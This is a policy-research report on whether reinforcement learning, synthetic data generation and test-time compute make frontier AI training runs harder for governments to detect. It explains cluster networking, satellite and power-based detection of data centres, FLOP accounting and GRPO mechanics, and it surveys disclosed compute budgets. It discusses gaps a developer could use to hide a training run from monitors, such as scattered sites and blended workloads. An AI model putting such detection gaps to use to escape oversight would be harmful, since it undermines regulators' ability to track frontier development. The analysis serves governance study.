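# Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and test-time compute: do they make frontier AI training harder to detect?

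## Why has a frontier training run been something governments could see?

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it needs. Until recently, making a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, took a single long computation on thousands of specialised chips, nearly always in one place. This made compute governance appealing, because a government could look for the site to learn who was building such a model. Developers now get a growing share of their progress from reinforcement learning, from training data written by models, and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer. All three consist largely of running a model, and it is much less obvious that this needs one enormous site.

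### Training and inference

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

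Pretraining is the first stage and has traditionally been the largest. A program feeds the model a vast body of text, compares its prediction for each token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which is fluent but not much use as an assistant because it only continues text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scorer such as a test program, a person or another model rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training covers everything after pretraining.

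Inference means using the model. Its weights stay fixed and it produces output one token at a time. RL involves both training and inference, because the model has to generate attempts by inference before they can be scored.

### One step of pretraining

Pretraining has been hard to spread across many sites because all the chips work on the same weights at the same time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the cluster that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. The cluster is small by frontier standards, with 63 servers (three of them spares) that each hold eight Nvidia B200 chips, but bigger runs use much the same procedure.

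At the start of a step, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and takes a different batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions for their batch. The eight chips inside a server divide the arithmetic and swap partial results over short links that carry 1.8 terabytes a second. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which show which way and how much to change each weight to reduce the error. Because each group processes different text, the groups get different gradients and have to average them before any weight changes, or the copies of the model would no longer match. They exchange gradients over the network between servers, where each server has eight connections of 400 gigabits a second. Every copy then applies the same update, and the next step starts.

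Such links are worth paying for because a training run exchanges gradients between servers at each of many thousands of steps. At two bytes per number, the gradients for 102 billion weights come to about 204 gigabytes. Eight 400-gigabit connections can move that in about half a second, while a one-gigabit line, such as an office might have, would take about 27 minutes. Both times are rough estimates, because real systems split up the traffic and overlap some of it with computation, but the large gap between them is real. *Pier* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to synchronise, identifies this communication between servers as the bottleneck for pretraining at extreme scale because it recurs in every iteration.

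Communication between chips suffers with distance, even inside one cluster. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports that as traffic spanned more blocks of a cluster, performance fell by up to 17 percent for operations in which many chips combine their data, and by up to 70 percent for transfers between pairs. The largest runs have nevertheless outgrown single buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta built for its Llama 4 models, which connects more than 100,000 chips across nearby buildings. The delay between two chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay between two in the same rack. So "one place" had come to mean a campus, and it took a good deal of engineering to make its buildings work as a single cluster.

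Because the servers work in lockstep, one slow server stalls the whole job, as Lablup points out. Adding servers can also cause problems. When the Solar Open engineers went from 16 servers to 60, their measure of training speed fell by more than a fifth until they rearranged how the servers shared the model. Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 405B ran for 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Anyone running such a job would need a strong reason to add long, unreliable connections to it.

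### What shows from outside

A large training run has physical features that outsiders can observe. The chips sit close together, so the run needs a very large building or a group of them. It also needs an industrial power supply and cooling equipment, much of which is outdoors. The hardware is too expensive to leave idle and the run lasts weeks or months, so power use stays high day and night.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based a case for policy on these features in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas chips are physical objects. They argued that computing power is detectable, that its owner can exclude other people from using it, that officials can count it, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making the large majority of the most advanced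 AI chips. As evidence that it is detectable, they pointed to the AI supercomputers of the time, which had tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts. The facilities housing them covered several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and needed permits. They also cited an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

Sastry and colleagues also focused on the development of models because it was large enough to detect, whereas finding every deployment would be extremely difficult. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. This reasoning depended on pretraining taking much more computation than fine-tuning and RL, as it typically did in early 2024. They acknowledged some weak points in footnotes, warning that training spread across many data centres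 might undermine detectability and that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by generating more output.

The first of those warnings was already coming true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers used several data centres. The companies have not disclosed how far apart those centres were. Developers normally pretrained a model at a single site, but they did not have to.

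The biggest sites have, if anything, become easier to spot. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of data centres, puts the site's power for computing equipment alone at 946 megawatts. A SpaceX securities filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 110,000 of the newer GB300s, followed by at least 220,000 more GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000. Together they have the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

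The entry also illustrates how outsiders do this. Satellite images showed crews clearing land in February 2025. By September there were 121 chillers on the site, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, and gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to October. For June 2026, the cooling equipment implied about 850 megawatts of computing load and the turbines could support about 900, both close to what the filing suggests. The analysts had access to the filing, so this wasn't a blind test, but a site like this would be hard to hide from anyone looking for it.

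### Three things that "detection" can mean

"Detection" can mean three things. The first is finding computing capacity, as the satellites did in Memphis. The second is finding out what that capacity is being used for. The third is establishing that a particular run crossed a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a law or an agreement imposes duties or a ban. A monitor can succeed at one of these and fail completely at the others.

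Finding capacity is the most advanced of the three. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covers 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites, which is a lot for a private group working from commercial imagery, permits and company statements. The rest may not be hidden, since the project mostly tracks sites planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that smaller sites are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount. The project's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A state with its own satellites and the authority to demand electricity records should achieve better coverage and accuracy, although Sastry and colleagues noted that a determined builder could, at extra cost, put a data centre underground or inside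 another industrial plant.

It is much harder to see what a data centre is being used for. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a maker of coding software, and a photograph of the roof can't show which of them is training a model and which is answering customers. The largest site by power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws up to about 1,037 megawatts and is part of Project Rainier, a network of Amazon data centres that Anthropic uses. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Rainier extended over three states and that most of its chips were doing inference. Anthropic says it uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Because the same hardware does both jobs, an observer who assumed that every giant site was being used for a giant training run would have been wrong about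 much of Rainier.

Most of the clues that a data centre is training a model can be measured by a cloud provider but not by a satellite. Sastry and colleagues observed that machines serving customers need constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads its data from local storage. Traffic between the chips also differs. Training moves large volumes of data in synchronised bursts, while inference, according to Si and colleagues, depends on small and medium-sized messages arriving quickly. Electricity use is the best clue available from outside, since a large training run draws high power steadily. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study that measures how often such a method would raise a false alarm. Ansari's example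 of a training run's power profile is BLOOM, a language model that consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which is a tiny fraction of the load at which Epoch AI takes an interest in a site.

Establishing that a run crossed a threshold takes more information again. The sum itself is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

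Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the work achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If all 16,384 of Meta's chips had run for the full 54 days at 40 percent utilisation, the Llama 3 run would have used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could estimate the number of chips from imagery and the peak rate from product sheets. Only the operator knows the utilisation, the duration and, most importantly, whether the chips were working on one model or on twenty.

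Seeing a very large site does not show that anyone has used it for a training run above a reporting threshold, because nearly any site of that size could now complete such a run in a short time. On the same assumptions, the whole of Colossus 2 would need less than three days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a run. In practice, regulators have relied on the figures that developers report. Ansari examined the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking those figures.

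### When progress comes from running models

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance as currently practised as "a governance of training". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers now commonly use more computation when running models (inference). *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two cases by where the extra inference happens. If it happens mainly when customers use a model, developers may have less need for power-intensive data centres, and rules that count training computation may become less effective. If it happens mainly inside the laboratory, as part of a larger training programme, the effects are more ambiguous and could include a return to larger pretraining runs.

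It is still unclear which of the three kinds of detection gets harder, and by how much, when progress comes from work that resembles inference. Capacity becomes hard to find only if the work can move to smaller or more scattered sites, or needs less hardware. The use of that capacity could become hard to identify even if no chips move, because RL and serving customers both consist largely of generating tokens. Whether a run crosses a threshold depends heavily on what counts as training. If a developer uses most of a run's FLOP to generate attempts at tasks, or trains on text that another model wrote a year earlier, it is unclear which chips' computation, and over what period, should count toward the total.

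## How do reinforcement learning, synthetic data and test-time compute use chips?

Reinforcement learning (RL), synthetic data and test-time compute all use chips to generate text, but for different purposes. RL uses the text to update a model within minutes or hours. Synthetic data is stored for a later training run. Test-time compute uses the text to help a finished model reach a better answer, and no training follows. RL makes the heaviest demands on a cluster because generation and training have to keep pace with each other.

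### One step of reinforcement learning

RL on language models has worked best on tasks with verifiable rewards, as Patel and AJ pointed out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In these tasks a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way, along with a variant, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through RL alone. Models have improved a lot since then, but few developers have described an RL run of that size in as much detail.

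DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each round, the model first wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 in all. Each answer, called a rollout, could run to 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek later doubled. Programs then scored the answers, with one reward for being correct and another for following the required format.

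The next stage compares each answer with the others in its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to almost +3.9, so a right answer changes the weights more when right answers are rare. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

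The trainer then changes the weights to make tokens from answers with positive advantages more likely and tokens from the others less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, the trainer clips the effect of large changes in a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. R1-Zero's trainer split the 8,192 answers into 16 batches and updated the weights once per batch.

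Finally, the new weights go to the rollout workers, the chips that generate answers, and another round starts. DeepSeek ran every phase on the same 512 Nvidia H800 chips, loading and unloading models as it went. Many other systems use separate chips for training and for generating answers. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that specialised generation software generates answers up to 12 times faster than general training software. The split creates a new kind of traffic, because the training chips have to send the weights to the rollout workers, about 62 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights. If there are many training chips, they also have to exchange gradients, much as in pretraining.

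The trainer doesn't have to send new weights to the generating side very often, though. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the paper, R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and 10,400 updates. At 16 updates a round, that makes 650 rounds of roughly 18 minutes each. A pretraining cluster has to synchronise at every update, but R1-Zero's generating side needed new weights only once every 16 updates. By the last update of a round, the trainer was using answers generated with weights that were 15 updates old. This lag is called the staleness of a rollout, and R1-Zero's training evidently worked despite some of it.

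The leading American companies may not use GRPO. Miahi and Belilovsky call it the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, but Patel and AJ expected large labs to keep using variants of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, whereas GRPO uses the group average instead. GRPO also has variants, such as Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). All of these methods generate answers, score them, update the weights and send out the new weights in the same order, so they use chips in broadly similar ways.

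### Counting the arithmetic

Let N be the number of active weights, meaning those the model uses for any one token. In many recent models, N is much smaller than the total number of weights. DeepSeek-V3, whose base model DeepSeek used for R1, has 671 billion weights but activates 37 billion per token.

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active weights, because each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N, which *sGPO* (2026), a paper on making RL more efficient, splits into 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. The same rule works for pretraining. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies 6 by 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

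Now suppose the workers generate T tokens and the trainer uses a fraction f of them. The ratio of generation to training is

2NT / (6N × fT) = 1 / (3f)

The size of the model and the number of tokens cancel out, so the ratio of generation to training arithmetic depends only on f, the share of generated tokens that the trainer uses. If the trainer uses every token, generation takes a third as much arithmetic as training. If it uses a third of them, the two take the same amount, and if it uses a tenth, generation requires more than three times as much as training.

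A model with 32 billion active weights uses 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP to write 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or about 41 million tokens in total. That answer length is realistic. *CTRL* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between generation and training, reports a median of 8,519 tokens for a model in its "thinking" mode, with almost a fifth of answers cut off at a 16,000-token limit.

| Share of tokens used | Generation (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Generation's share of the total |
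|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6 × 10^18 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 25% |
| One tenth | 2.6 × 10^18 | 0.8 × 10^18 | 77% |

The value of f can fall well below one because some developers discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward, since GRPO learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Hard problems are especially wasteful. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that a model almost never solves in 512 tries, on which ordinary RL can use enormous amounts of computation without the model learning anything.

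Developers can save some computation by stopping attempts early. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small extra model to predict, from a partial attempt at a customer-service task, whether the agent would succeed. When the prediction was confident enough, their system ended the attempt and used the predicted result as the reward. This cut the FLOP for training the agent by up to 47 percent with little loss in performance.

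The formula leaves out several computations that a developer would have to run. To calculate the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the developer must also run every answer through that model, which adds 2N per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts 10N per token for a full RL step with a reference model and 8N without one. If every generated token is used for training, adding the reference model reduces generation from a quarter of the total to a fifth. But the reference model's pass is also inference, since it changes no weights, so inference's total share rises to two fifths.

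Scoring answers can add more inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the weights of a learned reward model in the compute for every rollout token. Such a model judges answers that no simple program can check. DeepSeek used reward models of this kind for general questions in the last stage of R1's training. The one that judged helpfulness had the same architecture as R1, so judging an answer took about as much compute per token as generating it. Going over each answer k times in training instead lowers the ratio of inference to training compute to 1/(3fk), although R1-Zero's trainer went over each answer only once.

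Tools and environments add little to a FLOP count, but they take time. A coding agent may wait for a program to compile, and an agent learning to use a web browser waits for pages to load. Patel and AJ note that most such environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips. Even DeepSeek's simple answer-checking programs were slow enough that its engineers ran them alongside other work to avoid waiting for them.

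### Why generation takes so much chip time

Generation uses more chip time than its share of the arithmetic suggests, because it is limited by the speed of the chip's memory. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active weights from memory. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes. An H100 can read a little over three terabytes a second, so reading them all takes about 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so a chip working on a single answer would spend about 300 times as long reading weights as doing arithmetic.

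Engineers get around this by generating many answers at once, since one reading of the weights can serve all of them. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that with 256 answers in progress, each advanced at half the speed of an answer generated alone, so the batch produced 128 times as much text in the same time. But each answer needs its own working memory, which grows with the answer's length, and this limits the size of the batch. In training, the complete answer already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel and arithmetic becomes the limit instead, as Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues explain in *TIDE* (2026).

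For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026), in the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that RL achieves a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 on H800 chips, against 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the analysis's appendix gives a different range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10.

Suppose the 32-billion-weight model in the example trains at 30 percent of an H100's peak and generates answers at 5 percent. If the trainer uses every answer, training takes about 7 chip-hours and generation about 15. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but two thirds of the chip time. These utilisation figures are illustrative, but generation takes a similar share of the time in measured runs. Gholipour and colleagues found that it took 50 to 76 percent of the time for each step, and that longer answers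 increased the share. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58 to 71 percent for a much smaller model.

This affects estimates of a run's FLOP that are based on the number of chips and the hours they ran. Someone who mistook an RL run for pretraining and used the middle of Denain and Wu's pretraining range would overestimate its FLOP by a factor of two. With the appendix's figures, the overestimate would be by a factor of more than four.

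### Waiting for the slowest answer

Chips in an RL run also spend a lot of time idle. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits until every answer in the round is complete, and some answers are far longer than others. In *EfficientRollout*'s timings for one model, half the answers were complete within 13 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last one took about 88. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a more extreme case with DeepSeek-R1 running on 16 chips. The last eight or fewer answers, each more than 40,000 tokens long, took up 30 to 80 percent of the generation time, while most of the chips were idle.

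Better scheduling saves little time. Gholipour and colleagues tested a scheduler that knew the exact length of every answer in advance, and its finishing time was within 0.2 percent of an ordinary scheduler's. The work can't finish until the longest answer is done, however the other answers are spread out. In their tests, the chips generating answers were idle for 17 to 57 percent of the generation phase.

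When the trainer has its own chips, it and the workers take turns waiting for each other. *Minimize idle accelerators*, a Google Cloud post by Lamba and Kamal (2026), puts the idle time of clusters running RL at 40 to 60 percent. One remedy is asynchronous RL, in which the workers continue with slightly old weights while the trainer computes new ones. This keeps the trainer busier, but Lamba and Kamal say that it still has to wait for rollouts, especially if the developer wants them to be fresh. The workers can also still sit idle. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' tests, the workers' idle share rose from 17 to 27 percent as the permitted staleness went from zero to two updates, because the extra requests piled up on chips that were already busy.

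An idle chip draws less power than a busy one, so a cluster running a single RL job should have a more uneven power draw than a pretraining cluster. But idle chips are expensive, so operators have a strong incentive to give them other work, which could make this pattern harder for a monitor to detect. Google's engineers tested time-slicing, in which two RL jobs take turns on the same chips. When one job pauses, the software copies its state from the chips into the server's main memory and loads the other job in its place.

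The test raised the chips' duty cycle, the share of time in which they were doing any work, from about 40 percent to 70 percent. Duty cycle differs from utilisation, because a chip can be busy all day and still do little arithmetic while it waits for its memory. The test in *RL Post-Training*, by Lamba, Berce and colleagues, was also small. It used a single server with eight H100s, a model with 7 billion weights and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so it left out the very long answers that cause much of the waiting elsewhere. The paper calculates that perfect timing could bring the duty cycle to about 95 percent, but if both jobs need the chips at once, one of them has to wait.

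Other systems use idle chips within a single job. Jacob and colleagues built one that moves unfinished answers onto fewer chips and starts training on the freed chips, which made runs up to 1.36 times as fast. Uneven chip use is therefore a weak sign of RL, because it depends on how well the operator schedules the work, and schedulers are improving.

Rollout workers can also look a lot like chips that serve customers, because they often run the same software. NVIDIA (2026) describes how to generate rollouts with Dynamo, its system for coordinating inference across many chips. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs rollouts on chips that are already serving customers, since those clusters often have spare capacity. An operator could still see two differences in its logs. RL sends the same prompt many times, and its workers receive new weights every few minutes or hours, whereas a commercial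 service normally keeps the same weights for much longer.

### Generating training data

Synthetic data involves much the same work as reinforcement learning, but without the tight loop between generation and training. A model writes a large number of answers, documents or problems. Programs, people or other models then filter them, and the developer stores what is left. Training on that data can happen the next day or a year later, and at a different site.

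DeepSeek did this partway through R1's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how a model that had already gone through one stage of RL generated candidate answers. DeepSeek kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects, and fine-tuned on the resulting 800,000 or so samples. It then used the same samples to fine-tune six smaller models from other families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. This is distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 chip-hours, compared with 142,000 for the RL runs of R1-Zero and R1.

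The finished dataset is small. Even if each of the 800,000 samples had run to 10,000 tokens, the text would take up about 30 gigabytes, roughly half as much as the weights of a 32-billion-weight model. The trainer needs the dataset only once, so the chips that generate the data don't need a live link to the chips that train on it.

A model that solves a problem with probability p must write 1/p answers on average to get a correct one, as Setlur and colleagues note. If right and wrong answers are about equally long, a model with N parameters uses about 2N/p FLOP to generate each stored token and 6N for each training pass over it. At a success rate of one in a hundred, generation would take over 30 times as much compute as one training pass.

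In distillation, the model that writes the data and the model trained on it can also differ in size, which can matter more than the filtering. R1 has 37 billion active weights, so it uses about 74 billion FLOP to write a token. Training the smallest of DeepSeek's six distilled models on that token takes 9 billion FLOP per pass, or 27 billion for the three passes DeepSeek sometimes used. Even if DeepSeek had kept every answer, writing the data would have taken nearly three times as much compute as training this model on it. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, three passes of training would take about 17 times as much compute as the writing.

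The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much computation went into it. Patel and AJ give the example of Alibaba's Qwen, which used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of RL. The problems had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability. Finding them takes extensive filtering and repeated inference.

Setlur and colleagues show that generation can take place well before training. They collected correct answers to hard problems, then gave a model the opening part of each answer as a hint during a later RL run. The model reached the same reward on the training problems as the best alternative method with half the computation, including the computation used to collect the answers. Hints from a Qwen model also helped a Llama model, so the two models didn't have to be from the same family. Hints could also come from old RL runs or from ordinary use of a model.

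Data generation is easy to schedule because no training run is waiting for the results. A chip can start on the next answer as soon as it finishes one, so the operator can keep the batches full. The operator can also pause the whole job when customers need the chips. Training on the stored text, however, is ordinary fine-tuning or pretraining, and a large run still requires a cluster with fast connections.

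### Computing for longer on each answer

A model can use test-time compute to reason for longer before it answers, or to make several separate attempts from which a program picks the best or most common answer. R1-Zero used both methods. During training its answers grew longer, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Picking the most common of several answers to each problem then raised the score to 86.7 percent without further training.

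At two FLOP per weight for each token, one 10,000-token answer from a 32-billion-weight model takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed performs in less than a second. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) generates 128 answers to each problem with a model of about that size. Each answer is only around 820 tokens long, but together they take roughly ten times as much computation as the single 10,000-token answer. This computation recurs with every problem, whereas a developer trains the model once.

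Long reasoning and parallel attempts place different demands on hardware. In a long chain of reasoning, each token depends on the ones before it, so adding chips at another site doesn't help much. Parallel attempts are independent until the end, when only their answers have to be collected, so they could run on one large cluster or a hundred small ones.

The chips running a single copy of a large model still need fast connections, although separate copies don't need to exchange anything. If the weights don't fit on one chip, several chips have to split them and exchange partial results for every token. DeepSeek spread its model over more than one server even when it was only generating rollouts. The smallest useful unit for running a very large model may therefore be a group of well-connected servers, but that is still far smaller than a pretraining cluster.

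How steadily the chips work depends on who is using the model. Customer demand rises and falls over the day, and a person in a conversation won't wait long for a reply. A research team that runs thousands of copies of a model on a problem overnight can keep its chips busy and tolerate interruptions.

A chip performs the same operations to generate text whether the text goes to a customer, a training run or a storage disk. A company can also save an answer it generated for a customer and train on it later, if its terms allow. To tell test-time compute from the production of training data, a monitor would have to know where the text went.

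The table compares these workloads with pretraining. "Fast links" means connections between servers that are much faster than ordinary internet lines.

| Workload | Need for fast links | Steadiness | Tolerance of delay | Resemblance to commercial inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very high, across the whole cluster | High for weeks or months, apart from breakdowns | Very low; one slow server stalls the job | Low |
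| Reinforcement learning | High within the trainer and within each copy of the model; lower between trainer and rollout workers | Uneven, unless the operator fills the gaps with other work | Moderate; rollouts can lag several updates behind | High for the rollout workers, low for the trainer |
| Generating synthetic data | Only within each copy of the model | Steady if the operator wants it to be; easy to pause | Very high; training can happen months later | Very high |
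| Test-time compute | Only within each copy of the model | Follows demand from customers; can be steady for internal projects | Low in a live conversation, high for background work | The same thing when customers are the users; very high otherwise |

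## How much of the computation behind new capabilities now goes into these methods?

Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute to pretrain a language model as they used in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For DeepSeek-V3, released that December, the ratio was more than 500 to one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million H800 chip-hours of pretraining and 5,000 of post-training. Since then the balance has shifted a lot at some companies and only modestly at others. The most advanced developers don't publish these figures.

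### The first reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much compute had gone into RL for the early reasoning models. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, assuming that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL.

Epoch AI's estimate was too high. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek later reported for R1 with 2.8 million for V3, or about 5 percent. The share of FLOP must be lower still. At the H800's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, the 142,000 chip-hours used for RL itself could have performed at most 5 × 10^23 operations, which is already less than Epoch AI's estimate. At the 5 to 20 percent utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the total is between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3 percent of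 V3's pretraining.

Other models used even less. Nvidia spent 140,000 H100-hours on the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converts this to about 10^23 FLOP, under 1 percent of the computation used to pretrain the Llama model that Nvidia started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the RL stage used less than 0.01 percent as much computation as pretraining. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft), so some of the computation behind these abilities had gone into those other models.

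A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 shows that the model used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI interpreted this as RL compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company still spent little on RL but was working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

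### What developers have disclosed since

xAI seems to have been early in using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the bar for RL was about as large as the one for pretraining. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and treats it as a sign that xAI had reached parity.

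OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and RL, so outsiders have to guess, and their guesses differ. In November 2025, Ord thought that none of the three used quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but that they were probably close. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used under 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining. They think Google used more for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. They put Alibaba's Qwen at around 5 percent. They place OpenAI at the high end, saying that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

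Cursor, the coding-software company that shares the Colossus 2 site, has reported the highest shares. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor used 20 times as much RL for its Composer 1.5 model as for Composer 1, on the same base model, and post-training took more compute than pretraining that base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a February 2026 post on the company's forum, describes the model's features but gives no compute figures, so this report relies on Digital Applied's second-hand account. That account also gives only ratios, and exceeding the pretraining compute of a small base model takes far less compute than exceeding that of a large one.

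Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts 85 percent of the model's compute in "additional training and RL". The chart behind this figure is divided into Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Composer's own training. Kimi K2.5 is the base model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so the remaining 15 percent appears to be Moonshot's share. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot.

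The 85 percent is an upper limit on RL's share, because it includes continued pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the previous model, describes how the company first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code, and then began RL. Continued pretraining makes much the same demands on a cluster as ordinary pretraining. The RL itself, however, depended on many synthetic tasks, and Cursor used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model being trained has to rebuild it.

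Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, as Xiaomi did for a model of similar size, the base took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's additional training took over 3 × 10^25, about as much as Meta's entire Llama 3 run. The token count is an assumption, but only a large error would change the conclusion that Cursor's work on another company's base model was as big as a major pretraining run of 2024.

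Xiaomi has published the most detailed recent RL budget. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost at $2.6 million for the Pro model, which has 42 billion active weights, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. For Pro, 43.8 percent of the cost went on generating rollouts, 43.5 percent on training and 12.7 percent on grading, in which agents compared solutions to the same task. More than half of the money was thus spent on running models rather than training them. Each step used about 25,000 rollouts and at least 2.7 billion tokens, five times as many as a round of R1-Zero's training would have used if every answer had reached the final length limit. During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

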